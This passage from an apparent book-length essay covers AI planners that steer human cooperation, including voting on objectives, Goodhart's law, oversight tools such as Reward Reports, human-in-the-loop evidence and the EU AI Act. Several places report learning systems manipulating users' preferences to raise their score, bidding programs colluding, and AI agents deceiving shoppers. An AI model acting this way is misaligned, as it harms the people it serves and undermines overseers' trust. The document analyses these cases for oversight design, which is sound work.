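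Both trials were designed to help individuals, and neither measured whether people helped one another. The same method could compare, for example, several ways of organising a neighbourhood watch. But it assumes that one person's result doesn't depend on which version her neighbours get, which is usually false when people cooperate. Researchers would have to assign whole neighbourhoods to each version, which would leave them with far fewer observations.

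### Social credit in China

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a planning outline for the social credit system that called for better records of trustworthiness in government, business, society and the courts. Ministries and cities then built their own registers, blacklists and lists of exemplary people and firms. Accounts of the system often describe a machine that gives every citizen a score, but the legal texts set out more ordinary record-keeping.

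China's courts run the best-known blacklist. Under rules of the Supreme People's Court, they can put people who are able to pay a court-ordered debt but refuse on a public list of defaulters. People on the list may not buy plane or high-speed rail tickets until they meet the obligation. The penalty is harsh, but the rules for being listed and removed are fixed.

In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee describe a fragmented system that focuses on companies. In *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (2019), Severin Engelmann and colleagues studied nearly 195,000 published records from Beijing. Entries about bad behaviour mostly explained which act had led to which penalty, but entries about good behaviour were less clear. Citizens could therefore learn what to avoid more easily than what the authorities wanted them to do.

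Some cities experimented with points. Rongcheng, on China's east coast, started each resident with 1,000 points and added or deducted points according to a published table. Officials wrote the table, and no software tested different deductions to see which made people behave better. Commercial scores such as Sesame Credit, from the payments company Ant, rely more on automated data analysis, but they are separate from the government's blacklists.

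Officials have changed China's social credit system as a whole by trial and error. Cities tried out their own schemes, and in 2020 the State Council's office restricted them, requiring a legal basis for blacklisting and punishment. This resembles a human-driven loop, except that the authorities have published no consistent measure of success for deciding whether to keep or drop a scheme. The European Union bans social scoring, but China's example is little evidence of what a learning scoring system would do.

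### Engagement, civility, compliance and cooperation

None of these systems directly measures whether people give something up for the group. Someone who joins a furious argument under a BuzzFeed post adds to engagement. Someone who feels two degrees warmer towards the other party has become a little more civil, but may be no more willing to give up anything for its members. A defaulter who pays a debt in order to take the train has complied with a court.

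Paying taxes is closer to cooperation, because the money funds things everyone uses. An audit program can increase revenue by making free riding riskier, as the fine did in the coins game. The amount that audits recover does not indicate whether people would keep paying if the audits stopped.

The cooperation in Community Notes lies in the unpaid work of writing and rating notes, which benefits millions of people who do neither. The agreement between the two sides is not itself cooperation, because two raters who approve the same note need not have communicated or conceded anything. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) calls this agreement computational consensus, since an algorithm finds it without direct deliberation. As is usual with public goods, contributions are hard to sustain. Truong and colleagues cite a fall in the share of note writers who were still active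 after six months, from 63 percent in early 2023 to 44 percent in late 2024.

AI writers can supply the missing notes, like the bots that always contributed in Hintze and Adami's simulation. Miller and colleagues argue that the AI notes add to what people write, and 30 percent of the posts with a helpful note had only human-written ones. This doesn't show whether volunteers will keep writing notes once a program usually writes one first.

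Researchers could measure cooperation in the next reranking experiment by having participants play the coins game for real money with strangers from both parties. If people with the new feed contributed more, the ranking would have changed what they were willing to do for one another as well as how they felt.

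## Choosing and measuring the goal

Facebook's ranking promoted arguments because its score counted comments of every kind. A planner optimises for whatever its objective counts, so two planners with the same data about the same people can choose different rules if their objectives differ.

Suppose a planner has found two ways to divide a bonus pool among a team of four. Rule A pays them 12, 16, 22 and 50 coins, which gives a surplus of 100 and a Gini coefficient of 0.30. Rule B pays them 17, 21, 24 and 28 coins, which gives a surplus of 90 and a Gini coefficient of 0.10.

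| Objective | Rule A | Rule B | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 100 | 90 | A |
| Surplus × (1 − Gini) | 70 | 81 | B |
| Lowest income | 12 | 17 | B |
| Nash welfare | 21.4 | 22.1 | B |

The second objective is close to the AI Economist's. Nash welfare is the fourth root of the product of the four incomes, so a 10 percent raise increases it by the same amount whoever gets the raise.

The second objective also determines how much income the planner will give up for equality, which its designers may not have thought about. The planner would still choose rule B if its surplus were only 78, giving up more than a fifth of the team's income to reduce inequality this much. If the designers gave the Gini coefficient less than about half its present weight, the planner would choose rule A. The designers cannot determine the right weight from data about the team.

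### Who decides

The simplest method is to let experts choose the goal, as the researchers did in the AI Economist and the flower game. Experts can often foresee which measures people will game, but they have no special knowledge of how much income a team should give up for equality.

The people affected could vote on the objective instead. Suppose a firm with ten employees is choosing between three objectives: the total they earn, the total adjusted for inequality, and the lowest income. Six employees rank them in that order. The other four put the adjusted total first, the lowest income second and the plain total last. In a simple vote, the plain total wins by six to four, and the other four get their last choice.

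The firm could also combine the full rankings. The Borda count gives an objective 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. The adjusted total, which is the compromise, wins with 14 points, ahead of the plain total with 12 and the lowest income with 4. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, researchers have surveyed stakeholders and used voting rules to combine their preferences, both to match charitable donations with recipients and to decide which patients should get a kidney first.

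If the employees talk before they vote, they may change their rankings or think of a new option. One employee might explain that she can't pay her rent on 12 coins. The group might then agree to maximise the total as long as nobody gets less than 15, which excludes rule A. None of the three original objectives included a minimum. Tacchetti and colleagues write that training a system on votes or numerical scores gives only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They hope that language models will help people find agreement through discussion.

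But deliberation takes time, and confident speakers or a manager in the room can dominate it. In a large organisation, someone must also decide who takes part. Choosing participants by lot is one way to keep the organisers from picking people who agree with them.

### What voting cannot guarantee

A majority can choose a rule that is bad by almost any standard. Suppose rule C pays the same four people 2, 25, 28 and 33 coins. Three of them get more than they would under rule B, so rule C wins the vote three to one. But it does worse on all four objectives in the table.

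Voting on objectives instead of rules doesn't fully protect the fourth person. The other three could vote to maximise the median income, which is 26.5 under rule C and 22.5 under rule B. An income floor that no vote can remove would protect her, but the group has to agree on it before the majority knows who would benefit from breaking it.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their preferences, shows that better voting rules can't remove every problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. The Borda count violates the condition that a group's choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore decide the result by choosing which options to include. If the firm removes the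 lowest income from the ballot, the plain total wins by 6 points to 4, although nobody had ranked the lowest income first.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting method that picks one winner from three or more possible winners, without using chance, either lets one voter decide every result or sometimes rewards voters for lying about their preferences. In the firm, the six who want the plain total could pretend to prefer the lowest income to the adjusted total. The plain total would then win with 12 points, against 10 for the lowest income and 8 for the adjusted total.

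### Putting the vote inside the loop

In most of the studies described so far, the designers fixed the objective before the planner started. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a framework called Social Environment Design, in which the participants choose it again in every round:

1. The participants report their preferences among several measures of welfare, and a voting rule turns these reports into an objective.
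2. The planner changes the rules of the economy to raise that objective, but it may move only a limited distance from the starting rules.
3. The participants act in their own interest under the new rules for a while.
4. The participants vote again, and the economy continues from where it stopped.

In the coins game, where the planner was trained to win votes, people judged a rule by its results. Here they choose an aim instead, so they don't have to work out what a tax schedule will do, but they also don't know what they will get. If the result disappoints them, they can choose another aim in the next round.

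The framework doesn't guarantee a democratic vote. The voting rule can also include the planner's own preferences, and Zhang and colleagues allow an objective that depends only on those, such as revenue, so a platform could fit the definition while maximising its own profit.

Their example is a game in which simulated players pick apples, and an area that has been picked bare never grows back. The planner taxes the apples and divides the revenue equally. Its objective is:

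η × (all apples picked) + (1 − η) × (apples picked by the player with the fewest)

Zhang and colleagues set η to the players' average selfishness, a number between 0 and 1, so the players don't vote. The formula also assumes that selfish players care more about the total. That is doubtful, because a selfish person who gets 12 coins under rule A would prefer the more equal rule B. Zhang and colleagues wanted to propose a research agenda and released the game's code without results, so we don't know whether voting on the objective helps even in this simulation.

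If people reported the η they wanted, averaging the reports would encourage exaggeration. Suppose three people want 0.2 and a fourth wants 0.6. The average is 0.3 if everyone is honest, but the fourth person can raise it to 0.4 by reporting 1. If the group uses the median, the result is 0.2 whatever she reports. When the options lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to her favourite, nobody can gain by lying under the median. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result doesn't apply here because it assumes that people may rank the options in any order. But the median also gives the fourth person no influence, however strongly she feels.

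In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) argues more broadly for involving the public. In a system with a "human in the loop", an operator watches the software and steps in when it goes wrong. This works when everyone agrees on the goal, as passengers and pilots agree that the plane should land safely. When a system affects many groups with different interests, society must also decide how to trade off values and how to distribute the benefits and burdens. Rahwan summarises his proposal as human in the loop plus a social contract.

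Speed limits involve such a trade-off. A limit of zero would end road accidents, but nobody could drive, so regulators keep looking for a balance that people accept. Rahwan expects this balance to be harder to find with learning systems, because they may shift the trade-off in ways their programmers didn't intend. He and his colleagues built a public survey that collected more than 30 million decisions about dilemmas for driverless cars. A survey like this can show how opinion divides, but someone still has to decide what the cars should do when people disagree.

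### When a measure becomes a target

Even if everyone accepts the goal, the planner needs a number that tracks it, and using a number as a target can break its link to the goal. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *goodharts law* (2018), an account reposted on a blog, he traces it to a comment he made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had started to set targets for the money supply because it had moved predictably with other parts of the economy. These relationships then broke down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked, as a joke, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

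The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a stronger claim in the same decade, in a paper on evaluating social programmes. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one American school programme, contractors earned more if pupils' test scores rose, so they taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer showed how much the pupils knew, and the lessons got worse. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when planners measured output by weight, and the smallest when planners counted nails.

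A bonus for helping colleagues could fail in the same way. Suppose each employee does five real one-hour favours a week for colleagues and logs three of them. The firm then starts paying the same amount for every logged favour, whether it is an hour spent teaching a colleague or a forwarded file. Each employee cuts back to two real favours a week, because real help takes time away from collecting the bonus, and logs both along with six trivial ones.

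| Team's total per week | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Logged favours | 30 | 80 |
| Hours of real help | 50 | 20 |

A planner that maximises logged favours would count this as a success and might raise the bonus, which would make the problem worse. The firm would not see the problem in data from before the bonus, because people who logged more favours then may well have helped more.

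Campbell suggested using several imperfect measures and copying arrangements that had exposed cheating, such as the outside evaluator who discovered that contractors in the school programme were teaching the test. But if a firm adds all its measures to the planner's objective, employees can concentrate on whichever is easiest to fake, so the firm has to leave at least one out.

### Changing what people want

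A system can also raise its score without anyone cheating, by changing people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one the system recommends at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them is ahead by the third recommendation, so if it plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him.

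A cooperation planner could do the same at work. Suppose its objective is employees' satisfaction, and it gradually gets them used to helping colleagues in the evening. The table shows how satisfied an employee would be, out of 10, with her old and new working lives.

| | Old working life | New working life |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by what she used to want | 6 | 3 |
| Judged by what she wants now | 4 | 8 |

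She would rate her satisfaction 6 in a survey before the change and 8 in one after it. But she would be using different standards each time. By her old standards, her life fell from 6 to 3, and by her new standards it rose from 4 to 8.

The same four numbers could describe someone who had learned to enjoy working with others and no longer missed her evenings alone. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, that a different story with the same numbers can make the system's influence seem desirable. A comparison group could show that the planner caused the change, but not which set of preferences should count.

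Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each. A system that uses a person's initial preferences can lock her into them. For example, it would keep a conspiracy theorist believing in the conspiracy even if she began to doubt it. A system that uses her final preferences has a strong incentive to manipulate her. A system that looks only one step ahead has less scope for slow manipulation, but it may still choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust.

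The most cautious of the eight allows a system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the system had not acted. In the workplace example, this rule would block the change because the employee would be worse off by her old preferences. In Bob's case, the system could do nothing. The rule could prevent useful changes, since education and therapy often work by changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a simple solution exists, but point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

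For a workplace planner, it would matter how the change came about, which a satisfaction score doesn't show. If employees knew about the evening work in advance, agreed to try it and could easily go back, their new preferences would deserve more weight than if the planner had changed them without their noticing.

### When cooperation does harm

Cooperation can be the wrong goal if it comes at others' expense. Two shops that compete on price are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both keep prices high, each earns 3, and if both cut prices, each earns 1. A planner that rewarded them for cooperating would help them run a cartel, raising their combined surplus from 2 to 6. If their customers lose 5 from the higher prices, the shops and customers together are worse off by 1.

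Learning programs can also collude without a planner. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a study of repeated auctions in which bidding programs colluded more often when the winner paid its own bid than when it paid the second-highest bid. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first type of auction more competitive. In this setting, a good mechanism makes cooperation among bidders harder. A designer can avoid rewarding cartels by including outsiders' losses in the objective, but Rahwan warns that such losses can be hard to measure when they arise through long, indirect chains of events.

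Cooperation can also harm the group itself. Suppose an engineer delays a launch because she believes the product is unsafe. She risks her bonus and her colleagues' goodwill for everyone's benefit, which is cooperation in the sense used here. But a planner that measures cooperation by how quickly teams agree would record her as a defector. If it also controlled who worked with whom, it might move her to a project where she could not delay anything.

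A single dissenter can make others much more willing to disagree with a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing other participants, who were secretly working for Asch, give the same wrong answer. They repeated that answer about a third of the time, but far less often when one of the others gave the right answer. A planner that removes a lone dissenter might therefore silence people who privately agree with her.

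Conformity also wastes information. Suppose 25 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they answer independently, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. If everyone copies the first person to speak, the group is right only 60 percent of the time, even though everyone agrees.

### Is it legitimate if it works?

People might still object to being governed by a planner that has a good goal, measures it accurately and gets excellent results. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people deal with one another and with the authorities. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He concludes that this reliance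 threatens the legitimacy of those decisions, even if the results improve.

Danaher models this on the philosopher David Estlund's argument that even if some people know best, they may not force their decisions on others without giving reasons those others can understand. Danaher thinks that citizens under a coercive authority must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions. He doesn't think it is enough for them to know what a system is for and that it works, and he uses Amazon's warehouses to show where this leads. Workers there understand the system's purpose but can't find anything without its directions, because the software stores items wherever there is space. He also cites Pentland as actively pursuing the kind of society that critics of algorithmic government fear.

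Danaher weighs the loss of participation and understanding against the benefits of algorithms, which can help find tax evasion and may be less biased than officials. He doesn't conclude that governments should abandon them. His argument applies less strongly to a firm's bonus scheme than to a tax, because employees can leave a firm more easily than citizens can leave a state. It still applies to some extent, since many employees can't afford to quit.

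Defenders of learned rules can reply that a planner can propose a rule for people to adopt, change or reject. Koster and colleagues take this position and leave the final decision to elected representatives. The reply is convincing for a simple formula like the one from the flower game. A parliament or a staff meeting could read it, work out whom it would exclude and amend it before a vote. The reply is less convincing for a neural network, because voters could examine its aim and past results but not the rule itself.

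The reply fails if the system keeps learning after the vote, because people would have approved only an earlier version of the rule. They would need to vote on each new version or set strict limits on how far the rule could change, as Social Environment Design allows.

Advice can also become hard to refuse. Danaher notes that top chess players could be at a disadvantage when they teamed up with a computer, because they were too inclined to second-guess it. If a parliament usually gets worse results when it overrules its planner, its members may stop overruling it, and eventually few of them will know how to write an alternative. They would have a more meaningful choice, without having to design a rule themselves, if the planner had to submit several rules, such as A and B, each trained on a different objective, with a list of what each group would earn.

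## Human oversight of the system

Once a group has agreed on an objective, someone has to make sure the system follows it. Before launch, the overseers need to settle the objective, the actions the system may take, the data it may use, how often its rule may change, and what would make them stop it. The developers or the system will determine anything the overseers leave open.

In an invented example, a heat pump installation company has 240 fitters who work from six depots in crews of four, and a learning system assigns the crews every morning. Fitters can ask one another for help through an app. Answering takes time from a fitter's own job, which makes helping a social dilemma. The overseers might let the system choose the crews but not change anyone's pay, and let it use the app's records but not private messages.

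### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provides a form for recording such decisions. The table lists the form's six parts, with entries for the crew planner.

| Item | What the designers record | Entry for the crew planner |
|---|---|---|
| **1. System details** | | |
| Owner and dates | Who runs the system, who wrote the report, and when this objective applies | Operations department; March to August |
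| Contact and resources | Whom to ask and where to read more | A named engineer; test results on the staff website |
| **2. Optimisation intent** | | |
| Goal | The purpose, how far ahead the system plans, and why a fixed rule won't do | More help between fitters over four weeks; the old rota ignored who works well together |
| Performance metrics | What counts towards the score | Share of requests that the sender marks as solved |
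| Oversight metrics | What people watch but the score leaves out | Injuries, repeat visits, overtime, resignations |
| Known failure modes | How people or programs have gamed similar scores | Friends send each other easy requests |
| **3. Institutional interface** | | |
| Deployment agency | Whose role the system takes over | Six depot managers, who used to write the rota |
| Stakeholders | Who else has an interest, and their part in later reports | Fitters and customers; fitters' representatives comment on each report |
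| Explainability | Whether people can understand a decision | Each fitter sees the two main reasons for her crew |
| Recourse | How people can contest a decision | The depot manager can change a crew the same morning |
| **4. Implementation** | | |
| Reward and environment | How the designers built the score, and what the system can't observe | One point per solved request; help by phone is invisible |
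| Measurement | When the data might mislead | Depots with poor reception log fewer requests |
| Algorithm and data flow | How the system learns, and how often | Nightly update on the last 60 days |
| Limitations and tricks | Shortcuts, and small settings with large effects | New fitters start with an average rating |
| **5. Evaluation** | | |
| Tests before launch | Where and how the designers tested it | Simulation based on two years of rotas |
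| Validity | How far the tests apply to live use | Weak: simulated fitters never change how much they help |
| Performance standards | What the system must achieve | No rise in injuries; an experienced fitter in every crew |
| **6. System maintenance** | | |
| Reporting cadence | When the next review is due | Every 90 days |
| Update triggers | What forces an earlier review | Injuries above a set level, or a request from 24 fitters |
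| Changelog | What changed, when and why | Empty at launch |

The changelog is the main difference between these reports and older forms such as model cards, which describe a model at one moment. For example, a reader can see that the company stopped using injuries as a trigger two months after injuries began to rise. In their earlier policy paper, Gilbert and colleagues wanted trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups to use the reports, so that outsiders could audit design choices and challenge them in court.

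Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports for four existing systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. In the BlenderBot 3 report, they asked which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. These are good questions, but the examples don't test whether such reports improve human oversight. A report also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a system, which the company has to grant separately.

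### Ninety versions between reviews

The crew planner changes its rule every night, so it can go through 90 versions between two reviews. Overseers who examine only the current version can miss an earlier one that sent apprentices out without an experienced colleague for three weeks. Even a rule that stays the same needs repeated review, because fitters learn how it works and change what they do.

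This is why a Reward Report includes triggers as well as a schedule. Triggers can raise false alarms, however. If the company checks five measures a week, and each has a 5 percent chance of crossing its threshold by luck, the overseers will get about three false alarms in 90 days. They may then ignore a real one. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false alarms but take longer to reveal harm.

Overseers can also restrict how the system changes, or make its effects easier to see and undo.

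| Remedy | What it offers | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen versions | People work only under a rule that someone has reviewed | Respond quickly to new conditions |
| Limits on each change | No sudden jumps | Prevent slow drift |
| Untreated groups | An estimate of what would have happened anyway | Reveal much if the groups affect each other |
| Staged trials | Early mistakes affect few people | Reveal problems that appear only at full scale |
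| A tested return to the earlier rule | A way out that works when needed | Restore people's earlier behaviour |

With frozen versions, the planner keeps learning in the background, but the fitters work under the last version the overseers approved. If the overseers review the planner four times a year, the fitters work under four versions a year. Reviewing a version is easier if researchers can extract a simple rule from the one the planner learned, as they did in the flower game. Running a new version in the background shows which crews it would choose, but not how the fitters would react to those crews.

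Even if each change is limited, small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the planner may raise or lower the weight it gives to a fitter's past answers by at most 1 percent a night. After 90 nightly increases of 1 percent, the weight is almost two and a half times as large. The overseers therefore also need to limit how far the rule can move from the version they last reviewed.

Keeping some groups untreated is the only remedy here that helps measure whether the planner works. Suppose the share of solved requests rises from 60 to 72 percent in depots that use the planner, and from 60 to 69 percent in depots that kept the old rota. The planner's effect is then about 3 points, but without the comparison the company would have credited it with 12. The company has to compare whole depots, because if both groups shared a depot, the planner could assign the most helpful fitters to its own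 crews and look good partly by weakening the other crews.

A staged trial might start with one depot of 40 fitters, then move to three depots and then to all six, so that mistakes in the first stage affect only a sixth of the staff. But a small trial, like the reranking experiments on social media, can't show what happens once everyone adapts.

After two years, the depot managers may have forgotten how to write a rota, which would make it hard to return to the old system. The company can check by running a depot on the old rota for a week every quarter. Even a smooth return may not undo the planner's effects on people. In Haifa, parents kept arriving late after the day-care centres dropped their fine for lateness.

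For a planner like this one, frozen versions seem the best starting point. Their main drawback is that the planner adapts more slowly, but a company rarely needs overnight updates to its picture of who works well together.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Many rules rely on a simpler safeguard, a person who checks the software's decisions. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that this is quickly becoming the default in American policy on AI in government. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles. People in the loop approve each decision, people on the loop monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, and people over the loop set objectives and review overall results.

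*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Some forbid agencies to let software decide alone, some protect officials' freedom to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because agencies and vendors can use the human reviewer to avoid responsibility for harm.

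Much of the older evidence comes from the courts. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that the score made people more accurate, though less accurate than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the same experiment showed no gain in accuracy. Both say the score could affect Black and white defendants differently.

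*Man and machine* also describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well the judges oversaw the tool, because a judge who departs from it may be correcting an error or adding her own bias. The review cites signs of racial bias in such departures, but also a group of judges who did better than the algorithm.

Newer studies measure how many errors people catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested untrained people on pairs of faces that recognition software had wrongly matched. They caught about 80 percent of these errors when the software was at its strictest setting. But their ability to tell wrong matches from correct ones was only moderate, with a d′ score of about 1, where 0 is guessing. Under the standard model for d′, a reviewer with that score who catches 80 percent of wrong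 matches also rejects about 44 percent of correct ones. If 10 matches in 1,000 are wrong, this reviewer would catch 8 of them and reject more than 400 correct ones.

The same study found that stricter settings leave fewer errors but make those that remain harder to spot. A reviewer may therefore contribute less as the system improves and people have more reason to trust it.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist supervised a team of AI agents through three experiments. The scientist caught 12, 12 and 26 percent of the specialised agents' errors, and the agents caught many of the others themselves. The case study is too small to establish a general rate, but it is more useful for showing what kind of error the human caught. Agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense.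 For example, the scientist noticed that measurements were landing on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm, and an agent then corrected the code.

Good tools can help reviewers work more accurately and quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had people check debt cases that courts decide without hearing from the defendant. With an AI assistant that pointed them to evidence, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25 percent less time per requirement. However, they were checking legal paperwork, not another system's decisions. Explanations can also mislead reviewers. Gilbert and colleagues cite research in which doctors were more likely to accept an algorithm's wrong recommendation when it came with a paragraph of reasoning.

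*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, concludes that human reviewers are a weak safeguard unless they have the time, authority and information to correct the system. None of these studies gives an error rate for people overseeing a cooperation planner. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks.

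How often people step in also matters. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates platforms and sellers that trick shoppers' AI agents. The model assumes that a shopper who overrides her agent always picks the best product. Even so, overriding 10 to 20 percent of recommendations reduced the harm by only 9 to 20 percent, and overriding half reduced it by 59 percent.

When a planner steers a group, some problems appear only across many decisions, a difficulty that these tests mostly leave out. A depot manager who approves ten crews each morning may find every one sensible, but she won't notice that the same three fitters have spent eleven of the last twelve weeks with apprentices who can't help them. Someone over the loop has to look for such patterns, using measures that the planner doesn't optimise.

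Green proposes institutional oversight instead of reliance on individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public would then review that case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. The heat pump company could gather such evidence cheaply by adding 20 deliberately bad crews a month to the proposals, counting how many the managers reject, and correcting any they miss before anyone leaves the depot.

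### Who oversees the overseers?

Careful oversight is itself a social dilemma, because it takes effort and may annoy an employer, while most of the benefit goes to other people. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model that shows when reputation can keep overseers honest. The Aeon essay about Japan's forest detectives is based on this model.

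In each round, a person either meets a stranger who decides whether to trust her, or gets a chance to contribute to an institution. If the stranger trusts her, she can honour that trust at a cost or cheat. The institution turns contributions into penalties for cheats and closer monitoring. Strangers see only some of what people do, and they trust those whose last visible act was good. In the case most favourable to cooperation, where strangers never trust anyone without a record, a person does the right thing if:

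δ ≥ c / (p × q × r)

Here δ is her patience, the value she puts on a coin in the next round compared with one now. It is always below 1. c is the cost, p is the chance that others see the act, q is the chance of meeting a stranger in the next round, and r is what she gains from being trusted.

The next table uses the paper's settings with a cost of 0.4 for honouring trust and an assumed contribution rate of 80 percent. Contributing costs a third as much as honouring trust, and others see it 75 percent of the time instead of 25. An efficient institution produces 3 coins' worth of incentives from each coin it receives, and an inefficient one produces a third of a coin's worth.

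| | Cost now | Expected gain next round | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour trust, no institution | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.60 (impossible) |
| Contribute to the efficient institution | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Honour trust, efficient institution | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Honour trust, inefficient institution | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.31 (impossible) |

Without the institution, even the most patient person would lose by honouring trust. But fairly impatient people still gain by contributing to it, and their contributions make honesty worthwhile for many others. Lie-Panis and colleagues call this social leverage. It fails if the institution wastes what it receives or if too few people are patient. If people would cooperate without the institution, it is a small net loss.

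Visibility matters as much for the overseers of a learning system. If others saw contributions only one time in ten, the expected gain from contributing would be 0.10, less than the cost of 0.13, and nobody would contribute. Members of an oversight committee have a similarly weak incentive to do their work if nobody can see their decisions. The company could publish who reviewed each version, what they objected to and what happened next.

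The model is not based on data, and it leaves out people who use the institution for their own gain and differences in wealth and power. Both are obvious concerns when the company that profits from a planner also appoints its overseers.

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, model a guardian with its own interests. A sales platform labels sellers as good or bad and earns a commission on every sale, including sales by sellers who never deliver. Buyers rely on the labels, and sellers gradually copy whichever behaviour pays better. At the model's equilibrium, the share of honest sellers is:

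(1 − β) / (r × (1 − α) + (1 − β))

α is the share of honest sellers that the platform labels good, β is the share of dishonest sellers that it labels good, and r is now the value of an honest sale to each side. In the table, α is 0.9, r is 0.85 and the commission is 0.1.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sellers | 90% | 82% |
| Sales per 100 visits | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Sales where the buyer gets nothing | 5.8 | 14.0 |

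The looser labels more than double the number of cheated buyers, while the platform's sales rise by less than 1 percent. That gain still makes them the more profitable choice, especially if accuracy costs money. The platform can't loosen them too far, because buyers stop buying beyond a certain β. If it can set its own commission, an accurate system may become the most profitable option, so the outcome depends on how the guardian earns its money. In the heat pump company, an operations department whose bonus depended on solved requests would have a similar reason to ignore fake ones. Someone else should pay the overseers, and their pay should not depend on the planner's score.

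An honest overseer can still enforce an objective that the people concerned never accepted. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that humans must keep authority over collective purposes, and that this authority must be accountable to those it affects. He writes about groups of AI agents and presents no experimental results, but the principle applies at least as well to groups of people. He draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between everyday rules, the collective choices that set them, and the constitutional rules about who may make those choices. At the company, depot managers could approve the crews and a committee could set the planner's limits, but the fitters would need a say in who sits on the committee. Törnberg also notes that an experiment can test whether a system sticks to its objective, but not whether the objective is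 legitimate.

### What the European Union's AI Act requires

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain uses since February 2025. These include social scoring, in which a system rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. An employer could normally base a fitter's bonus on how often she helps her colleagues, but probably could not legally use the same score to decide who gets a place in the company nursery.

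Article 5 also bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A planner that slowly gets people used to evening work might stay within the law, because the harm is hard to prove and the technique may not count as deceptive.

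Article 14 requires human oversight of systems that the act classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assign work based on people's behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate staff, so the crew planner would be covered. The developer must build such a system so that overseers can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its decisions and stop it. Under a separate article, the employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch.

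These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until then, workers on digital platforms must rely mainly on the Platform Work Directive where their country has adopted it.

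The act partly covers systems that keep learning. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. The crew planner could therefore go through its 90 versions without a new assessment if they stayed within the documented limits. The wider those limits are, the more the planner can change without being reassessed.

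Several of the steering systems described earlier fall outside some or all of these rules.

| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking of a social media feed | Generally not high-risk, but the ban on manipulation applies |
| Program that selects tax returns for audit | Generally not high-risk |
| Points table that officials write and apply by hand | Not an AI system, so even the ban on social scoring doesn't apply |
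| Manager who adjusts a bonus formula in a spreadsheet | Not an AI system |

Whether the act applies depends on the technique used as well as its effect. If the heat pump company had managers revise a simple formula every quarter, Article 14 would not apply, even if the fitters ended up in the same crews.

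## Feedback channels for the people being steered

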